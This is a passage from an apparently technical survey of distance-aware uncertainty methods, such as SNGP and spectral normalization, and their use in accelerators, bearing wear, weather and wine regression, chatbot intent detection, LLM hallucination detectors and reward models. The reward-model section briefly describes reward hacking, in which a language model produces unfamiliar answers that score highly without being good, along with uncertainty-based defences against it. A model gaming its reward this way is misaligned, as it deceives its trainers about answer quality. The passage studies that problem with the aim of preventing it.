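| Distance-based error bound | An upper limit on L_true | A maximum error for each input | Refuse inputs whose bound exceeds a tolerance |
| Robust conformal set | Test data are exchangeable with the calibration data, apart from changes of length ε or less | The set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average | Send inputs with large sets to an expert |
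| Coverage under attack | The same, with a separate evaluation set | A minimum coverage for ordinary sets, with high probability | Decide whether small sets are safe enough |
| Accept-or-reject learning | Limits on the training inputs and labels, and a small λ | A maximum average error on any test set that the algorithm accepts | Decide whether to use a model at a new site before collecting labels there |

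Only the distance-based bound can flag individual unfamiliar inputs. In the first example, where the training error was 0.1 and the constants summed to 8, a user who can tolerate an error of 1 could accept inputs up to (1 − 0.1)/8 = 0.11 from that training point. If L_true were 17 instead of 3, the safe distance would be only 0.04, even though the training data might be the same.

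## Use in engineering and in language models

Distance-aware models are well suited to engineering. Sensors record physical quantities, so distances between inputs are often more meaningful than pixel distances between images. The most important states, such as those shortly before a failure, are also rare in the training data.

### Particle accelerators

The Spallation Neutron Source, a particle accelerator at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, depends on power converters whose capacitors can lose capacitance with age and then fail. Measuring the capacitance takes nearly a week. Goldenberg, Schram and colleagues (2023), in *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions*, trained networks to predict the capacitance from electrical waveforms that existing sensors record. They had almost no labelled measurements, so they used 1,792 samples from a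 circuit simulation. The familiar samples had capacitances of 2,900 to 4,000 picofarads (pF). The unfamiliar samples, at 2,500 to 2,800 pF, represented more worn capacitors.

Each input contained 7,000 numbers, which the first layer reduced to 64. No such layer can be bi-Lipschitz, by the dimension argument. The group compared a spectrally normalized first layer with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which projects each waveform onto the 64 perpendicular directions that capture most of the training data. The waveforms all had lengths above 39, and the SVD shortened them by at most about 0.015. It also kept distances between features closer to the original distances than the spectrally normalized layer did. Both versions then used spectrally normalized residual layers and an approximate Gaussian process, much like SNGP.

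The table shows root-mean-square errors and calibration errors, averaged over 15 training runs:

| Method | Error, familiar (pF) | Error, unfamiliar (pF) | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, SVD | 5.2 | 40.5 | 0.019 | 0.334 |
| Gaussian process, normalized first layer | 5.5 | 68.9 | 0.072 | 0.347 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.7 | 146 | 0.165 | 0.260 |
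| Quantile regression | 5.9 | 139 | 0.020 | 0.291 |

The distance-preserving models predicted the capacitance of worn capacitors much more accurately, but their uncertainty estimates for those capacitors were no better than the other models'. Goldenberg and colleagues call all four methods' estimates equally poor. Only the Gaussian-process models used spectral normalization, which may have improved accuracy simply by constraining the weights.

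The SVD preserves distances among waveforms like those in the training data, but if a new kind of fault changes the signal only in directions outside the chosen 64, the SVD removes that change before it reaches the Gaussian process. The group tested the system only in simulation because it had just two labelled sets of waveforms from the real machine.

Rajput, Schram and Somayaji (2023), in *Uncertainty Aware Deep Learning for Particle Accelerators*, used similar models to predict faulty beam pulses at Oak Ridge and to simulate the Booster accelerator at Fermilab. *Uncertainty Aware ML-based surrogate models for particle accelerators* (2022) describes a training penalty for the Booster model, meant to keep the factor by which the network scales distances between 0.75 and 1.25. If every distance obeyed these limits, the network could reverse the order of two distances only if the larger was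 less than 1.67 times the smaller. But a penalty applied to training data doesn't guarantee that the limits hold for unfamiliar inputs.

### Regression under distribution shift

Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Regression*, extended their density-based classifier to regression. They train a network to predict a mean and a variance, freeze its feature extractor, and fit a density model that estimates how common each feature vector is in the training data. They then retrain the output layer with a variance that is inversely proportional to the estimated density. If the density falls by a factor of 100, the predicted standard deviation rises tenfold and the predicted mean stays the same. Like the classifier, the method does nothing to prevent feature collapse.

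In one test, models learned to predict hourly temperatures from data that a weather station had recorded between 2009 and 2016. The unfamiliar data came from another station in 2022. In a second test, models learned to predict the quality of red wines and then had to judge white ones. The table shows how the typical error and the predicted standard deviation changed from familiar to unfamiliar data, with temperatures in normalized units:

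| Method | Weather, error | Weather, predicted | Wine, error | Wine, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.09 → 0.15 | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.62 → 0.82 | 1.14 → 1.04 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.08 → 0.14 | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.60 → 0.80 | 1.15 → 1.09 |
| SNGP | 0.13 → 0.27 | 0.15 → 0.23 | 0.65 → 0.87 | 1.36 → 1.66 |
| DUE | 0.13 → 0.27 | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.64 → 0.82 | 1.26 → 1.27 |
| Density-Regression | 0.08 → 0.14 | 0.09 → 0.09 | 0.60 → 0.81 | 1.16 → 1.07 |

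Bui and Liu emphasize that their method, Density-Regression, had the lowest calibration error on the unfamiliar data, at 0.23 for weather and 0.43 for wine, compared with 0.29 and 1.09 for SNGP. But Density-Regression did not become more uncertain on average in either test, although its errors grew by at least a third. SNGP became more uncertain in both tests, but it made larger errors at the second weather station, and its predicted standard deviation for wine was nearly twice its actual error.

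In a third test, Bui and Liu trained networks to estimate depth in indoor photographs and then tested them on street scenes. Density-Regression's calibration error rose from 0.08 to 20.7 and the ensemble's from 0.09 to 22.6, so neither gave usable uncertainty estimates outdoors. They did not include SNGP or DUE in this test. All three tests used recorded data, not a deployed system.

### Wear in ball bearings

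In *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics*, Razzaq and Zhao (2025) estimated how worn a ball bearing is from its vibrations and temperature. Their model PC-SNGP (first called PG-SNGP) adds a physical model of wear to SNGP. During training, a second loss term penalizes differences between the network's predicted rate of wear and the rate the physical model gives for fatigue, abrasion, ageing lubricant and debris. A second model, PC-SNER, keeps the physical model and spectral normalization but uses an evidential output layer.

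They trained on four bearings from a public laboratory dataset and treated another bearing as unfamiliar, although it had run at the same speed and load. These are the best mean squared errors on that bearing:

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| PC-SNGP | 0.0116 |
| PC-SNER | 0.0016 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.0068 |
| Ensemble of 30 networks | 0.0012 |

The ensemble was the most accurate, and PC-SNGP had nearly ten times its error. Razzaq and Zhao instead emphasize distance awareness, which they measure as the correlation between an input's distance from the training data and the model's uncertainty. PC-SNGP scored 0.41 and PC-SNER 0.47. They left the score blank for every model without spectral normalization because they considered such models to have no distance awareness. But the formula uses only a distance and an uncertainty, so they could have computed it for the ensemble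 too. The results therefore do not show whether the constraint made uncertainty follow distance more closely.

Removing spectral normalization raised the error from 0.0116 to 0.0332 for PC-SNGP and from 0.0016 to 0.0032 for PC-SNER. Removing the physics raised PC-SNGP's error much more, to 0.92. Razzaq and Zhao also altered the inputs adversarially and considered it a success that uncertainty stayed low even under the largest changes, although a distance-aware model should become less certain if a change takes the input far from the training data. Two further tests also used public laboratory data, and the paper reports no deployment.

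Liu and colleagues recommend combining several SNGP models where possible, because an ensemble captures uncertainty that one set of features misses. None of the bearing tests included such an ensemble.

Other papers use SNGP without major changes. *Efficient Training of Probabilistic Neural Networks for Survival Analysis* (2024) uses it to predict the time until an event, a common task in medicine. *Adaptive Catalyst Discovery Using Multicriteria Bayesian Optimization with Representation Learning* (2024) uses SNGP's uncertainty estimates in a search for new catalysts.

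### Requests that a chatbot cannot handle

SNGP's first language test used BERT, an early transformer model that turns a sentence into a vector of features. The CLINC dataset contains requests for 150 services, such as a chatbot might offer, along with requests that fit none of them. The models trained only on the 150 services and then had to detect the rest. The DDAR paper reports these results:

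| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 |
| DUQ | 96.0% | 0.059 | 0.917 |
| Ensemble of ten | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 |
| DDAR, 256 prototypes | 97.5% | 0.014 | 0.969 |

SNGP, a single model, detected out-of-scope requests about as well as the ensemble. DDAR, which uses learned prototypes and no gradient penalty, did equally well, so a Lipschitz constraint was not necessary for this result. The task suits these methods unusually well because the list of services defines exactly which requests are familiar.

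### Obstacles specific to language

A bi-Lipschitz constraint requires a distance between inputs, and text has no agreed distance. "Book my flight" and "Cancel my flight" differ by one word but ask for opposite things, while "I need a plane ticket" shares no words with the first request but means nearly the same. A network could preserve distances between the vectors for individual words, but sentences of different lengths have different numbers of vectors.

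Transformers have skip connections, and *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* lists them among the networks suited to SNGP, but their attention layers have no global Lipschitz bound. An attention layer replaces each token (a word or part of a word) with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on products of the tokens.

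Suppose each token is a single number, every weight matrix equals 1, and the tokens are 0, a and −a. The first token's output is 0. If we raise that token by a small amount δ, its output changes by about

δ·(2a² + 1)/3.

The layer therefore stretches this change 67-fold when a is 10 and 6,667-fold when a is 100. Spectral normalization cannot prevent this, since the weight matrices already have norm 1. Language models usually rescale their token vectors before attention, which limits a and makes the layer's Lipschitz constant finite. The constant can still be far above 1, while the residual-block theorem requires each branch's constant to be below 1.

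The third obstacle is that a general language model has no clear boundary of familiar data. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* that the original training text is enormous and usually secret, and that a model may perform poorly even on parts of it. Familiar wording is also weak evidence that a model can answer a question correctly. A question about an obscure chemist can look like thousands of questions in the training data even if none of them contained the answer.

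### Distances between hidden states

Researchers can still measure distances between a language model's hidden states, the vectors that its layers compute for each token. Vazhentsev and colleagues first used the Mahalanobis distance of a whole answer's average hidden state from the centre of the training examples. On most datasets this identified bad answers no better than chance. They then made three changes:

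1. Compute the centre and covariance from individual tokens, using only answers that were good enough.
2. Measure each new token's distance in every layer and average over the answer. Subtract a similar distance from general text, so that merely rare wording does not count as a warning.
3. Train a linear regression to predict the answer's quality from these averages and the probability that the model gave to the answer.

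The first step makes the distance measure resemblance to good answers, whether or not the question is familiar. On two datasets, leaving out the bad answers raised the score by 0.2 to 0.3.

Their score measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are removed. A random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. For a new task, they trained the regression on all the other datasets. The hybrid method combines a distance-based regression with the answer's probability after training:

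| Dataset | Answer probability alone | Regression, same task | Regression, new task | Hybrid, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQUAD (medicine) | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 | 0.283 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 | 0.644 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 | 0.770 |

On new tasks, the regression sometimes did worse than the answer's probability alone, so this kind of detector can fail when a user needs it most. The hybrid method did better, but on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA it scored almost the same as the probability alone. Distances transferred better than raw hidden states. SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on hidden states, scored between −0.10 and 0.24 on new tasks.

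Both distance methods added 5% to 8% to the time needed to produce an answer, whereas methods that generate several answers and compare them added at least 315%. The tests covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Later work also uses hidden states, though often without measuring distance from familiar data:

- *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses several versions of the Mahalanobis distance and fits each to the training data of one task, which again requires labelled or at least chosen examples of what is familiar.
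- *Grounding Probes* (2026) averages a second model's hidden states over an answer and uses logistic regression to estimate the probability of a hallucination, an unsupported statement. The regression takes under half a millisecond, although running the second model takes longer.
- *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) measures how much the direction of a token's hidden state changes from one layer to the next.
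- *D-Score* (2026) arranges an answer's hidden states in a matrix and counts the singular values that are large relative to the largest. If they are 10, 6, 2 and 1 and the threshold is half of the largest, the score is 2. A high score is a warning sign. Despite the paper's use of the word "spectral", this is unrelated to spectral normalization.

These detectors read the states of models that others have already trained, so they do not make those models preserve distances.

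A Lipschitz bound does appear in one line of work described by *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025). It compares a model's hidden state h with the state h\* of an ideal model and bounds the epistemic uncertainty by

2·‖W‖·‖h\* − h‖,

where W is a weight matrix. Nobody can observe the ideal model, so the method approximates the difference using a few interpretable features. As with the unknown Lipschitz constant of a true function, the bound is only as reliable as this substitute.

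### Reward models

Reward models have a clearer boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. As the language model changes, it may produce unfamiliar answers that score highly without being good, which is called reward hacking. A reward model that detected unfamiliar answers could limit this.

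*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies SNGP to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that compares two answers to the same prompt. The model does not score each answer separately because preferences between answers do not determine their individual scores. One model may score two answers 3 and 1 while another scores them 13 and 11. An ensemble of these models would seem very uncertain about each score, although both prefer the first answer by the same margin.

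They trained on 6,766 pairs. The Gaussian process hardly changed accuracy, which was 87.3% on the RewardBench test, compared with 87.7% for an ordinary output layer. If the model was too uncertain about a pair, a router sent it to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and stronger model. The table shows accuracy on another test, RM-Bench, when the router chose pairs by uncertainty or at random:

| Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
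|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The uncertainty therefore helped to find pairs that the small model got wrong. But random choice is an easy baseline, and the comparison does not show whether SNGP would beat a simpler router that sends the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50:50.

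Xu and colleagues also used the router while training a language model. With about 18% of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1, the trained model won 29.8% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard test, against 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% with no routing.

These results are weak evidence for distance preservation. The group applied spectral normalization to the linear output layer in the transformer blocks, which does not give the attention layers a Lipschitz bound. They also did not report a version with the Gaussian process but without normalization, so the Gaussian process may account for the whole effect.

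Other methods lower the reward for uncertain answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) subtracts a penalty that grows with the Mahalanobis distance between an answer's features and those typical of the language model's answers before reward training. Distance is therefore measured from a definite reference set, but the method also penalizes good answers that are unusual.

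Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, argue that an ordinary reward model, which returns a single number, provides no principled measure of uncertainty. They propose predicting a distribution of rewards r and replacing it with the cautious value

−β·log E[exp(−r/β)],

where a smaller β means more caution. If the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2 and β is 1, the value is 0.57 instead of the average of 1. For a normal distribution, the formula subtracts the variance divided by 2β from the mean. A Gaussian-process output layer could supply that variance, but if unfamiliar answers have collapsed onto familiar features, the variance will be too small and the formula will hardly lower their reward.

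*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction instead. The standard conformal guarantee requires exchangeable data, but training the language model gradually changes its answers.
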